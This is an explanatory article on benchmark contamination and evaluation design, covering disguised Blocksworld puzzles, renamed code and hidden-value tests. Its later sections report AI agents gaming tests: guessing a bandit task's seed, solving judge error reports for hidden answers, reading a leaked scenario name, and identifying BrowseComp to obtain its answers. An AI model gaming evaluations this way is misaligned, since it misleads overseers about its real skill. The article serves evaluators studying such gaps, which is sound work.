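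One change of wording had a much larger effect. When the puzzle defined knights as liars and knaves as truthful, the models got almost every puzzle wrong, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. If so, the models were applying a rule tied to the old definition rather than recalling individual puzzles, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

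The models were also learning to solve the puzzles. As training continued, the memorisation score on training puzzles rose, but so did consistency and accuracy on unseen puzzles. The score can rise even when consistency improves because it also depends on accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 20 to 100 per cent while consistency rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the memorisation score increases from 0.16 to 0.5. The model fails on more changed puzzles that it had solved in their original form, but it also solves far more changed puzzles than before.

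Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved results on puzzles with other numbers of people. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52 per cent of unseen ones. When every training answer was wrong, GPT-4o-mini did not improve, but Llama3-8B did, perhaps because most of those answers still identified some of the people correctly.

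A model with a large variant gap can still have real skill. Its score on the variants is a better guide to how much skill it has, and the gap measures how far the original score overstates that skill.

### When the score holds

The absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because training on one part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest of it. Spiesberger and colleagues saw scores rise on both seen and unseen items in their experiment with Olmo 3 and MuSR. They then tried two other benchmarks, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short programming tasks). In each case, the model trained on copies or new versions of half the items. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows accuracy on a related benchmark before and after training.

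| Benchmark and training data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, regenerated items | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
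| MBPP, new versions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Comparing scores on the two halves would reveal the exact copies of MBPP, where the scores differ by 14 points, but would reveal nothing on MuSR, where training raised both scores by about 20 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of that benchmark.

Much smaller amounts also had an effect. In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues gave three models 10,000 training examples, of which 500 were regenerated MuSR items. Scores on unseen items were 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the regenerated items. Each seen item had four relatives among the 10,000 examples, a rate based on what the researchers found for MBPP in Olmo 3's real training data. However, relatives of MuSR items made up 5 per cent of the examples, which seems a lot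 for one benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the model's score on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which it scores well above chance. If only the main score rises, the model has probably learned something specific to that benchmark. A rise in both is harder to interpret. For example, training on new versions of MBPP also raised scores on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, by nearly 12 points. The model may have become better at programming in general, or the two benchmarks may have a lot in common.

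An evaluator can also change the structure of the task to see how far the skill extends beyond the template. Sun and colleagues built 40 problem generators and fine-tuned Qwen models on particular templates. They tested the models on harder problems from the same template, problems that combined two learned methods, and problems that needed a new method. For example, a model trained to find common divisors of whole numbers and to factorise polynomials might be asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training clearly helped with harder problems from the same template, gave limited help with combined problems, and hardly helped with problems that needed a new method.

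Combining skills may be easier in programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model was trained to write programs that simulate moving objects. It then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems with unfamiliar combinations of features, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost none that involved a new kind of motion, and its scores on the hardest versions of familiar problems were in single digits.

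For the shop question, the evaluator could combine a discount with a currency conversion, after checking that the model can do each alone. They could also reverse the question, giving the final bill and asking for the price before the discount. If the model fails, the evaluator should not claim that it has the wider skill. But the failure wouldn't prove that the model used a shortcut on the original questions, because people who have learned one method often struggle to adapt it too.

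### Distributional contamination and its proposed remedy

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this problem distributional contamination. The test items are new, but the model has seen so many with the same pattern that it can bypass the reasoning the items are supposed to require. This is one of five types in the paper's taxonomy, which classifies contamination by the safeguards it gets around. In direct contamination, the test items reach the training data. In derivative contamination, the model has trained on the documents the items came from. In temporal contamination, it has learned how an event turned out before the evaluator asks for a prediction. In acquired contamination, it finds the answers during the test.

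Keeping the test set private prevents only direct contamination. For distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues propose changing the items in ways that preserve the skill being tested, or generating new items from a published generator. The evaluator must choose the changes before scoring and report results for both the standard and the changed items. If the two scores differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof. A smaller difference is no evidence of it.

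This remedy can fail when the generator is public. If a developer trains a model on a million questions from the shop generator, the model has probably seen all 288 instances that the ranges in the earlier example allow. Even if the generator could produce unlimited instances, new ones would resemble those the model trained on. The model would score close to 100 per cent on both the originals and the variants, so the procedure would not detect a problem.

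Spiesberger and colleagues' results on MuSR show that this can happen. RandomCalculation is another example. Wu and colleagues trained a model on 700 sums of each length and measured its progress on another 300, so that model had practised for any later test from the same generator. Angulo and colleagues themselves note that distributional contamination leaves no sign of inflation in the score, so it is odd to rely on a difference between two scores from the same generator to detect it.

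The remedy helps when the changes go beyond what the model has practised, such as new discount rates for a model trained only on 10 per cent discounts. Publishing the generator also lets other researchers check its answers and draw instances beyond the original release. But once the generator is public, developers can train on every kind of change it makes, so an evaluator testing for the wider skill would need changes it does not produce.

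Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that whether such practice counts as contamination depends on the claim being made. They also audited 38 documents, including developers' system cards and benchmark papers, and found that only 8 per cent fully reported a check for distributional contamination. None of the 12 system cards mentioned such a check for the evaluation being audited.

### Published seeds against private ones

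With a generator, developers can also publish some instances and withhold others that are equivalent on average. PARAMETR-Bench is using this to test whether contamination from published seeds can be detected. It published instances from one set of seeds on the website Hugging Face, with their answers, so that they would be likely to enter future training data. It keeps a second set of seeds private. If a future model has memorised the published instances, it should do better on them than on the private ones.

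The first results, from the end of May 2026, provide a baseline for four models. The baseline is useful because one set of seeds may happen to be easier than the other. If models trained before publication already score 3 points higher on the public seeds, a 3-point gap in a later model means little. The comparison should therefore look at how much the gap grows, with the same judge grading the answers each time. The evaluation's developer plans to repeat it after about a year, once model developers have had time to train new models on the published data.

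He would treat a null result as evidence that the framework resists contamination even after direct exposure, but the files may never have entered the model's training data, or may have been too small a part of it to have an effect. The model may also have learned how to do the tasks from the published examples, which would raise its scores on both sets equally. Training on many other seeds from the public generator would have the same effect.

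The experiment may also be too small to detect a moderate gap. Each set has 16 instances, four seeds for each of four tasks. Together they produce about 1,900 pass-or-fail marks for each model, but these are far from independent, because a mistake in reading an image can spoil every later step. If scores on instances of the same task had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the sets would be 20 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 7 points. A true gap would then have to be about 20 points for the experiment to detect it four times in five.

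A null result would be more informative if the developer first fine-tuned an open-weight model on the published instances. If that model showed no gap either, the comparison could not detect even known exposure. If it showed a clear gap, a null result for a later model would make heavy memorisation of the published instances less likely. The later model could still have learned the generator's tasks without the wider skill.

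## Whether the model recognises the original task under new names

An evaluator who suspects that a model has practised a well-known task can randomise the names in the task while keeping its structure the same. If the model recognises the original task, it can swap the old names back in and use whatever it remembers about the original, including published answers.

### Blocksworld and its disguise

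Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time. The solver gets a starting arrangement and a goal, such as the orange block on top of the blue one, and must list the moves in order. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) gave language models 600 of these problems in plain English, then the same problems under new names.

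In the original task, the hand can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block. In the disguised version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "on the table" becomes "planet", "nothing is on top" becomes "province", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony" and "the hand is holding the block" becomes "pain". The solver can attack an object only if planet and province are true of it and there is harmony. Afterwards pain is true of the object and the other three conditions are false.

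Here is the solution to one problem in both versions. The blue block (object b) starts on top of the orange block (object c), and the goal is to put the orange block on top of the blue one.

| Step | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
| 2 | Put down the blue block | Succumb object b |
| 3 | Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
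| 4 | Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

Another version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits. In every version, a program carries out the model's plan step by step and accepts any plan that reaches the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

Recognising Blocksworld helps a model because one method solves every instance: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. With five blocks this takes at most 16 moves, because at most four blocks need taking down and at most four need stacking, at two moves each. A model that knows this method and can translate the new names will solve any number of new instances, so generating more of them does not reveal that it is relying on a known method.

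### From GPT-4 to o1

The table shows how many of the 600 problems some models solved. The prompt included one worked example for the first two models and none for the others.

| Model | Original | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

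Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 probably solved the original problems by matching patterns, since reasoning should still have worked after the names changed. But the disguised prompt differs in more than its names. The original explains the rules in ordinary sentences, whereas the disguised version lists which conditions must be true before and after each action. It also uses words such as "attack" and "pain", which have meanings of their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems, saying that doing so would be harmful.

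Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version. This confirms that the versions have the same structure, but not that they are equally hard to read, because the program ignores what the words mean. It is therefore a poor substitute for a competent solver when checking whether a change has made a task harder.

The o1 results come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), who tested both o1 models, which reason at length before answering, within a week of their release. By then the misleading words had been public for about two years, so o1's training data might have included them. Because the words had never changed, a model could learn them like any other fixed part of the task.

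To test for this, the researchers created new random strings as names, and o1-preview's score fell from 317 to 224. Earlier exposure to the old names may explain part of the fall, but the researchers also changed the prompt from English to a formal planning language, and GPT-4 had also done worse on random strings than on misleading words. The 224 solutions are more informative than the fall, because no model could have learned the new strings in advance. o1-preview must have worked from the rules in the prompt, either by applying them directly or by recognising Blocksworld from its structure. Evaluators can prevent models from learning the names in advance by drawing new ones for every test, and PlanBench includes code for this.

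### Replacing the names a few at a time

A later study, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), was designed to separate the difficulty of the puzzle from the difficulty of its vocabulary. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times. They changed only the names, replacing a larger share with meaningless ones each time.

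| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 25 per cent | 25 |
| 50 per cent | 19 |
| 75 per cent | 15 |
| All | 16 |

The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length when the names changed, so the fall in the success rate must come from the names. The size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 40 problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 52 to 80 per cent with the original names and 26 to 55 per cent with all of them replaced.

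The gradual decline is some evidence against translation. If the model had been mapping the puzzle back to Blocksworld, a few familiar names should have been enough for it to recognise the puzzle, and its score should have held steady until nearly all of them were gone. Instead, the model was already solving eight fewer problems when half the names remained. But with so few problems, it is hard to tell a steady decline from a sudden one.

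The scoring rule may also have contributed. Debnath and colleagues counted a plan as wrong if it used an action name missing from the renamed version. A model that translated the puzzle, solved it and then wrote "pick up" instead of the new name would therefore score nothing. They found that the fall came entirely from malformed and impossible actions, because the model never declined to answer. An evaluator can count correct plans in the old vocabulary separately, since these show that the model recognised the puzzle.

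The results were less clear when the problems themselves differed between the two vocabularies. On a separately generated set of 40 ordinary and 40 disguised problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved 12 of the ordinary problems and 14 of the disguised ones, so the disguise seemed to do no harm. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 16 ordinary problems and no disguised ones. Debnath and colleagues had no explanation for the larger model's result, but a difference of two problems could easily be due to chance, and the two sets may not have been equally hard.

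The study offers a way to match problems for difficulty when an evaluator can't use the same ones in both versions. It uses a long-established method from automated planning that estimates difficulty as if actions never undid anything, so a block with nothing on top stays that way. The method counts the rounds of actions needed to reach each unmet goal and adds the counts. The total doesn't depend on what the names mean. On Blocksworld, its rank correlation with the length of the shortest solution was 0.89, where 1 would mean that it ordered the problems exactly by that length.

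Debnath and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, and o1-preview dates from 2024. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often the leading models of 2026 succeed on disguised puzzles.

### Planning in the new terms or translating back

A model can score well on disguised Blocksworld problems by planning with the new words or by translating them back into Blocksworld. Either method supports the claim that the model can solve Blocksworld problems however they are described. Reducing an unfamiliar problem to a familiar one is a good way to solve it, and finding the translation takes some reasoning. But if the claim is that the model can plan in an unfamiliar setting from the rules alone, success through translation is only further evidence that it can plan in Blocksworld.

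Giving the model the translation tests whether recognition was the obstacle. When Valmeekam and colleagues did this, GPT-4 solved 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 4 per cent or less without the translation and about 34 per cent on the originals. Failure to recognise the puzzle therefore explained only a small part of GPT-4's difficulty. The same control would be more informative for a model like o1. If its score rose close to the 98 per cent it achieved on the original problems, finding the translation had been the main obstacle. If the score hardly changed, the model might already have found the translation or might have trouble using it.

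On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds on an original problem, 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 seconds with random strings. Translating the new names back into the original ones would take extra time, but so would planning with unfamiliar words, so response times don't show whether the model recognised the original task.

A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer, can provide more direct evidence. The disguised prompt does not mention blocks, tables or stacking, so a trace that uses these words shows that the model has recognised the puzzle. The evaluator can search the traces for these words and compare the model's scores on problems where they appear and problems where they don't. Their absence is weaker evidence, because a model may translate the new names back into the original ones without writing this down. OpenAI kept o1's traces private, so outside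 researchers could not run this check on it.

Changing a rule can reveal a translation without access to the trace. Suppose that putting a block down on the table now makes it unusable, so that the hand cannot pick it up again or stack anything on it. In the disguised version, "succumb" simply no longer makes "province" true. The solution in the earlier table now fails at its last step, because the blue block is unusable. But there is a red block on the table with nothing on top, and the solver can use it:

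1. Unstack the blue block from the orange block.
2. Stack the blue block on the red block.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the blue block.

The new solution has no more steps than the old one. A model that has read the rules can find it, while one that has translated the puzzle back into Blocksworld and applied the usual rules will put the blue block on the table. The evaluator should also set the changed puzzle in plain English, to measure how often the model overlooks the new rule when the names are not disguised.

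Disguised puzzles can also be compared with puzzles that have no familiar original. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained language models on thousands of planning problems, then tested them on disguised puzzles and, separately, on two puzzles that were not in the training problems. They found that training on examples alone did not produce robust planning on problems unlike those examples. If a model does well on disguised versions of familiar puzzles but badly on equally hard new ones, recognition is a likely reason. But the new puzzles must be new to the model's whole training, not just to its final stage.

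### Renamed code and respelled languages

Program code is easy to disguise, because a computer runs it in the same way whatever the programmer calls the variables and functions. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used this to build ClassEval-Obf, a renamed version of a benchmark of Python programs. The model reads a program and an input and predicts the output. They replaced the names in four ways:

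- numbered placeholders, such as "var1" and "var2"
- strings of look-alike characters that are hard to tell apart
- terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine
- misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers up

They also renamed 96 solutions to competitive-programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on these, averaged over five runs.

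| Model | Original | Numbered | Look-alike | Other field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Le and colleagues take the falls as a sign that familiar names help models retrieve memorised patterns. This can't be the whole explanation, because all four methods remove the original names but their effects differ widely. Look-alike strings did the most damage to every model, probably because they make variables easy to confuse. Evaluators who want to remove cues without making the program harder to follow should choose names that are meaningless but easy to tell apart. The results on ClassEval were less regular, and they are also less certain because they cover only 37 programs.

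The researchers also asked models to summarise the programs, which shows whether a model can still tell what a program is for. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from its original code, but after renaming it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game. GPT-4o's scores for its own summaries of whole programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 on ClassEval, but only from 73.4 to 70.1 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench programs are short, have uninformative names to begin with and often use standard methods, so their purpose is still clear from their structure after renaming.

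Models can sometimes recover the original names even when they are unlikely to have seen the code before. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, replaced the names in the code of 51 recent Java projects and asked three language models to suggest the originals. They chose projects the models were less likely to have trained on, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash may still have trained on them. In the best setting, the suggestions matched the original names exactly 16.42 per cent of the time overall and 32.93 per cent of the time for data fields. Four older techniques averaged 1.86 per cent.

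Exact matches understate how much the models had understood. In one case a model suggested "logger" for a field that the programmer had called "log". A model can infer such a name from what the code does, which is part of the skill that an evaluator of code understanding wants to measure, whereas recalling the name from a published copy is not. The results on recent projects give a rough idea of how often models infer the exact name. If a model recovers half the names in a famous program, it has probably seen that program before, though the comparison with recent projects is only fair if the code and the amount of surrounding context are similar.

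Original names can also remain in places where the evaluator did not replace them. Queyrut and colleagues did not let models search configuration files, because the files might contain the old names. An evaluator should also check comments, file names and error messages.

*LINGOLY-TOO* (2025) uses puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which the solver works out the grammar of a little-known language from sentences and their translations. A model that already knows some of the language can skip this work, so the benchmark disguises the words by respelling them consistently. For example, if the ending "-ta" marks the past tense and the new spelling turns *t* into *k* and *a* into *o*, then "-ko" marks it in every sentence.

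The new spelling has to preserve any pattern the puzzle depends on. If an ending changes after a vowel, swapping vowels with consonants would destroy the rule the solver is supposed to find. A lower score may also just mean that unfamiliar spellings are harder for a model to process.

### Answering the original question

Recognising a task can also lower a score if the model overlooks a change and answers the original question. This *reversion* seems to have happened when models ignored a puzzle's statement that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. To detect it, the evaluator has to change the correct answer as well as the names.

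Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that led to different outputs, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. They removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily match the old one by chance. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output for nine programs with their original names, five with look-alike names and three with misleading names. GPT-4o also gave the old output relatively often, while DeepSeek V3 never did on these programs.

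The original names therefore seem to prompt some models to recall old outputs, and renaming makes this less likely. But renaming doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate overall. On the original inputs, look-alike names lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by about 24 points. An evaluator should report reversions separately from other errors, because one can fall while the other rises.

A similar tendency may explain some of o1-preview's errors on impossible problems. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model identified 27 as impossible but gave a full plan for 54. With random strings as names, it identified 16 and gave a plan for 79. It may have answered as if these were the usual solvable problems, or failed to detect the contradiction. The evidence for the first explanation would be stronger if its plans had solved the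 unaltered problems.

### Asking the model to name the source

An evaluator can check for recognition directly by asking the model what the disguised task is.

1. Let the model solve each disguised problem in the usual way.
2. Show it the same problem in a new session. Ask whether it is a version of a known task, which one, and what each new name stands for.
3. Ask the same questions about invented tasks that have no known original.
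4. Compare the model's scores on problems where it named the right source with its scores on the others.

The new session matters because asking beforehand could prompt the model to look for a source it would otherwise have missed. The invented tasks show how often it guesses. If it calls a third of them Blocksworld, a correct answer on the real ones is weaker evidence that it recognised them. Asking what each name stands for also helps, because a model can guess "Blocksworld" just from being given a planning puzzle.

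The comparison in the last step can mislead if the easier problems are also easier to recognise. Setting each problem under two different sets of names reduces this risk. Suppose an evaluator sets 300 problems in this way, making 600 attempts, with these results:

| Attempts | Number | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Source named | 400 | 300 (75 per cent) |
| Source not named | 200 | 80 (40 per cent) |

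The model's solve rate is 35 percentage points higher when it names the source than when it doesn't. Suppose that for 120 of the problems, the model named the source under one set of names but not under the other. If it solved 78 of these (65 per cent) when it named the source and 60 (50 per cent) when it didn't, the gap on these problems would be only 15 points. Most of the original gap would then come from differences between the problems.

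The score on unrecognised problems is better evidence for a claim about unfamiliar tasks, if there are enough of those problems. If the model names the source nearly every time, the evaluator needs a task with a different structure, because more new names are unlikely to help. The check can also be wrong, because a model may use a resemblance to a known task without being able to name it, or may name a source it did not use. Changing a rule of the puzzle tests for both errors.

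The evaluator should ask whether the model recognises the benchmark as well as the task. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, from the form of the questions and obtained answers to the benchmark. Correcting for 11 unintended solutions lowered the model's score in one configuration from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

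## Whether the model can work out the hidden values

Some tests deliberately hide a value to see whether the model can work it out. For example, a shop question might leave out the discount, give an earlier bill of £48 for 3 boxes priced at £20 each, and ask how much 7 boxes priced at £25 each will cost. The first 3 boxes would have cost £60 at full price, so the discount is 20 per cent and the answer is £140. But if the question arrives in a file called "shop_20_off", a model can reach £140 without looking at the earlier bill.

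When a model infers a hidden value from evidence the task provides for that purpose, such as the earlier bill, the inference may be the skill the evaluator claims to measure. If the model instead infers the value from the generator, the grader or a label, it can get the same score without using that skill.

### When finding the value is the skill

Developers often train robots in simulation and change the simulated physics from one attempt to the next, because the real world never quite matches the simulator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained the controller of a robot hand this way, varying properties such as cube size and friction. The controller never received these values, but it had a memory of the attempt so far, so it could learn about them from how the cube responded to its fingers.

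To test whether the controller was working out the hidden physical properties, the researchers erased its memory partway through simulated attempts. The hand slowed down, then sped up again as it gathered new experience. Much the same happened when they changed the physics instead. A separate network could also predict some of the physical properties from the controller's memory. The controller therefore seems to have identified the physics, rather than relying on one cautious way of moving that works everywhere.

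If the claim is that a robot can cope with unfamiliar physics, working out the hidden values counts as a success. Trying to prevent this, for example by changing the friction every second, would test a different skill.

In one PARAMETR-Bench episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out a detector's layout from the data instead of the image. This case is harder to classify. The data were part of the task, so nothing had leaked, but the task was also meant to test whether a model can extract information from images.

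PARAMETR-Bench reports separate scores for several skills, including scientific reasoning and reading data from images. If a mark for the correct layout counts towards the image score, that score is too high. An average over seeds is also harder to interpret when the model reads the image on some seeds but not on others. The developer noticed this in the log of the model's tool use, since the final answer would not have revealed it.

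Even the credit for physics has a limit, because the developer thinks the method would rarely work on real data.

### A guessable seed

In a bandit task, a program chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose each time. It must use some choices to find out which option is best, and the skill lies in losing little while doing so. Suppose one option pays £1 on 60 per cent of tries and another on 30 per cent. A program that tries each of them ten times before settling on the better one earns about £3 less, on average, than one that knew the better option from the start.

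Shao and colleagues describe a bandit task whose payoffs came from a pseudo-random generator. The generator's seed was guessable, and the test program also took it as a visible setting. One agent assumed that the seed was 42. Another searched about 200,000 candidates and found the one that reproduced the first data it had received. With the seed, it could calculate the hidden payoffs and choose the best option in every round. The score rose from about 0.4, for a genuine strategy, to a perfect 1.0.

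A program is meant to learn the payoffs by trying the options, but the agent inferred them correctly from other evidence. Its code opened no private files and looked like a strong bandit algorithm. The score was more suspicious, because a program that learns by trying the options will almost always make some poor choices early on.

Shao and colleagues separate three questions about a case like this: whether the test exposed something, whether the agent used it, and whether the score overstates the agent's skill as a result. An agent may read a hidden file and then ignore it, in which case the score is still sound. For the overstatement they use a simple measure:

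*G* = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

For the bandit task, *G* is about 0.6. *G* is only as reliable as the comparison score. The best comparison score comes from rerunning the same agent after the evaluator has closed the shortcut, but often the only score available is from a different attempt.

### Errors that revealed the answers

A grader can also reveal hidden values while the model is still working. If it reports that an answer of £150 is £10 out, the correct bill must be either £140 or £160. The model can usually find out which by submitting a second answer.

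*EdgeBench* describes an agent doing this on a larger scale. The task was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the judge reported the size of the error on each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent treated the errors as equations and solved them for the hidden values. It then submitted a table of the answers, which scored 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

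An agent can use feedback here without cheating, because the benchmark measures how well agents learn from their environment, which includes the judge's scores. An agent that uses the errors to find a fault in its model of the flow has learned something that should help with other flows. The agent with the table of answers had learned only about the test and not about fluids, because the table would be useless for any case outside the hidden set.

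Shao and colleagues calculate *G* for this task as 0.835. That is a fair measure of how far the table's score overstated the physics in it, but not of how well the agent could have done honestly. If the agent had had no access to detailed errors, it might have used its 400 submissions to improve a physical model and scored above 0.165.

In another task, an agent tried to find the target data for a stock-market problem on the web. The task's network restrictions blocked its requests, so the attempt didn't affect the score. Both episodes, like the walker's fixed seed, come from the benchmark's development, not its official results.

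### A scenario name that gave away the trap

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover a hidden cause by experiment. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven components, including the engine and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. The simulator then tests that design on 1,000 drones, and the score is the percentage that survive.

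The hidden values are hard to work out because the agent sees damage only on the drones that come back. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, which is why many of the survivors have broken antennas. An agent that takes this damage as a sign of weakness will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones. To do well other than by luck, an agent has to work out why the survivors have the damage they do.

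In early runs, some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed. Chen and colleagues traced this to the simulator, whose replies included the scenario's internal name. One name contained "trap" and "env_shift". An agent read it and concluded in its log that conditions would change between the trial batches and the final test, which it had not learned from any drone.

The leak affected 13 models. Their final reports repeated the scenario's name in between 20 per cent (Grok-4.20) and 62 per cent (GLM-5.1) of runs, and stronger models generally did so more often. In the runs where the report repeated the name, survival was on average 18.5 points higher than with the name removed, ranging from 9 to 28 points across models. Giving agents a balanced sample of drones, without the bias towards survivors, raised survival by only 8.7 points. The two figures cover different runs, but they suggest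 that the name helped agents more than removing the main difficulty of the task did.

Both measurements have weaknesses. An agent can use a name without repeating it, or repeat it without gaining anything, so the percentages only approximate how many runs used the leak. The largest gain, GLM-5.1's rise in survival from 66 to 94 per cent, is also hard to explain, because Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible designs achieve only 78 to 85 per cent. Even an agent that knew the scenario perfectly should not beat the best design, so something other than the name probably contributed.

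DeepSeek V4 Pro, running as a coding agent, spent so many steps exploring the simulator's interface for a shortcut that many of its runs never produced a valid final design. Chen and colleagues counted those runs as failures and left them out of the average survival rates. They removed the name from the simulator's replies before collecting their main results, in which the best of 30 models reached 68.0 per cent.

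In the game, each agent must submit a written explanation with its design, and a panel of language models marks the explanation. This is useful because an agent can find a good design by trial and error without understanding why it works. In the second group of scenarios, only two runs reached the top band for survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. However, marking the explanation doesn't protect against a leak, because an agent that has read the scenario's name can explain the trap without working it out.

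### How many guesses a secret is worth

An agent with the generator's code can test a guess at the seed by running the generator and comparing the output with the part of the task it can see. The number of possible seeds therefore determines how long a search takes. The table assumes a million guesses a second.

| Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|
| 200,000, as in the bandit task | 0.2 seconds |
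| Every second of the past year | 32 seconds |
| 2³², about 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion | 585,000 years |
| 2¹²⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

Each extra bit in the seed doubles the work of searching for it. On average the search succeeds halfway through, and a thousand computers would make it a thousand times faster. Searching 2³² possible seeds would then take about four seconds, but searching 2¹²⁸ would still be impractical.

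These times apply only if every seed is equally likely and the generator uses the whole seed. A 128-bit seed derived from the time of day has no more possible values than there are times of day. If a program shortens the seed to 32 bits, the search takes 72 minutes again. With many ordinary generators, someone who sees enough of the output can calculate the rest without guessing the seed.

A few questions can be enough to identify a short seed. Suppose a generator uses one 32-bit seed for a whole series of shop questions, each of which leaves out the discount. Each question shows one of 8 numbers of boxes and one of 9 prices, which makes 72 possible combinations. The first question rules out all but about 60 million seeds, and after six questions usually only the true seed fits. That seed determines every later discount. With a 128-bit seed, about 21 questions would contain enough information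 to identify it, but no computer could search through that many possible seeds.

A long seed cannot make up for a small set of instances. The shop template in the earlier example has 288 instances, so a 128-bit seed that selects one of them hides only about 8 bits (log₂ 288). Anyone can ignore the seed and work out the answers to all 288.

The part that the model doesn't know may be even smaller. If the model can see the boxes and the price, and the discount is one of four equally likely values, the hidden information is only 2 bits and a guess is right a quarter of the time. If one discount is much more common than the others, the hidden information is less than 2 bits, however long the seed is.

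Feedback makes hidden values drawn from a small set even easier to find. A model that can submit repeatedly, and is told only whether each answer is right, needs at most 288 attempts to cover every instance. The agent in the fluid-flow task made more attempts than that.

The number of possibilities matters when the task depends on a value staying unknown, or when a model could store the answers beforehand. It doesn't matter for an ordinary shop question, where the model can see every value and calculates the bill on the spot.

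### Simulating a generator without running code

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a seed without a code interpreter. They gave models a seed and the code of a simple pseudo-random generator, and the models had to work out the generator's output by reasoning. The table gives the percentage they got right. For numbers between 0 and 1, an answer counted as right if it was within 0.01.

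| Model | Whole numbers, 0 to 9 | Numbers between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 92.3 |

The models did worse when the output had to follow a bell curve. That calculation needs two random numbers, and by the second one the generator's internal number had grown so large that the models made mistakes multiplying it.

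So a model may be able to predict a test's values by reasoning alone if it has both the code and the seed, at least for a simple generator. The experiment does not show that models can recover an unknown seed by reasoning alone, which would require repeating the calculation for each candidate. At 500 words of reasoning each, the 200,000 candidates in the bandit case would take 100 million words. Removing the code interpreter would therefore have stopped that search, but might not have stopped the agent that assumed the seed was 42.

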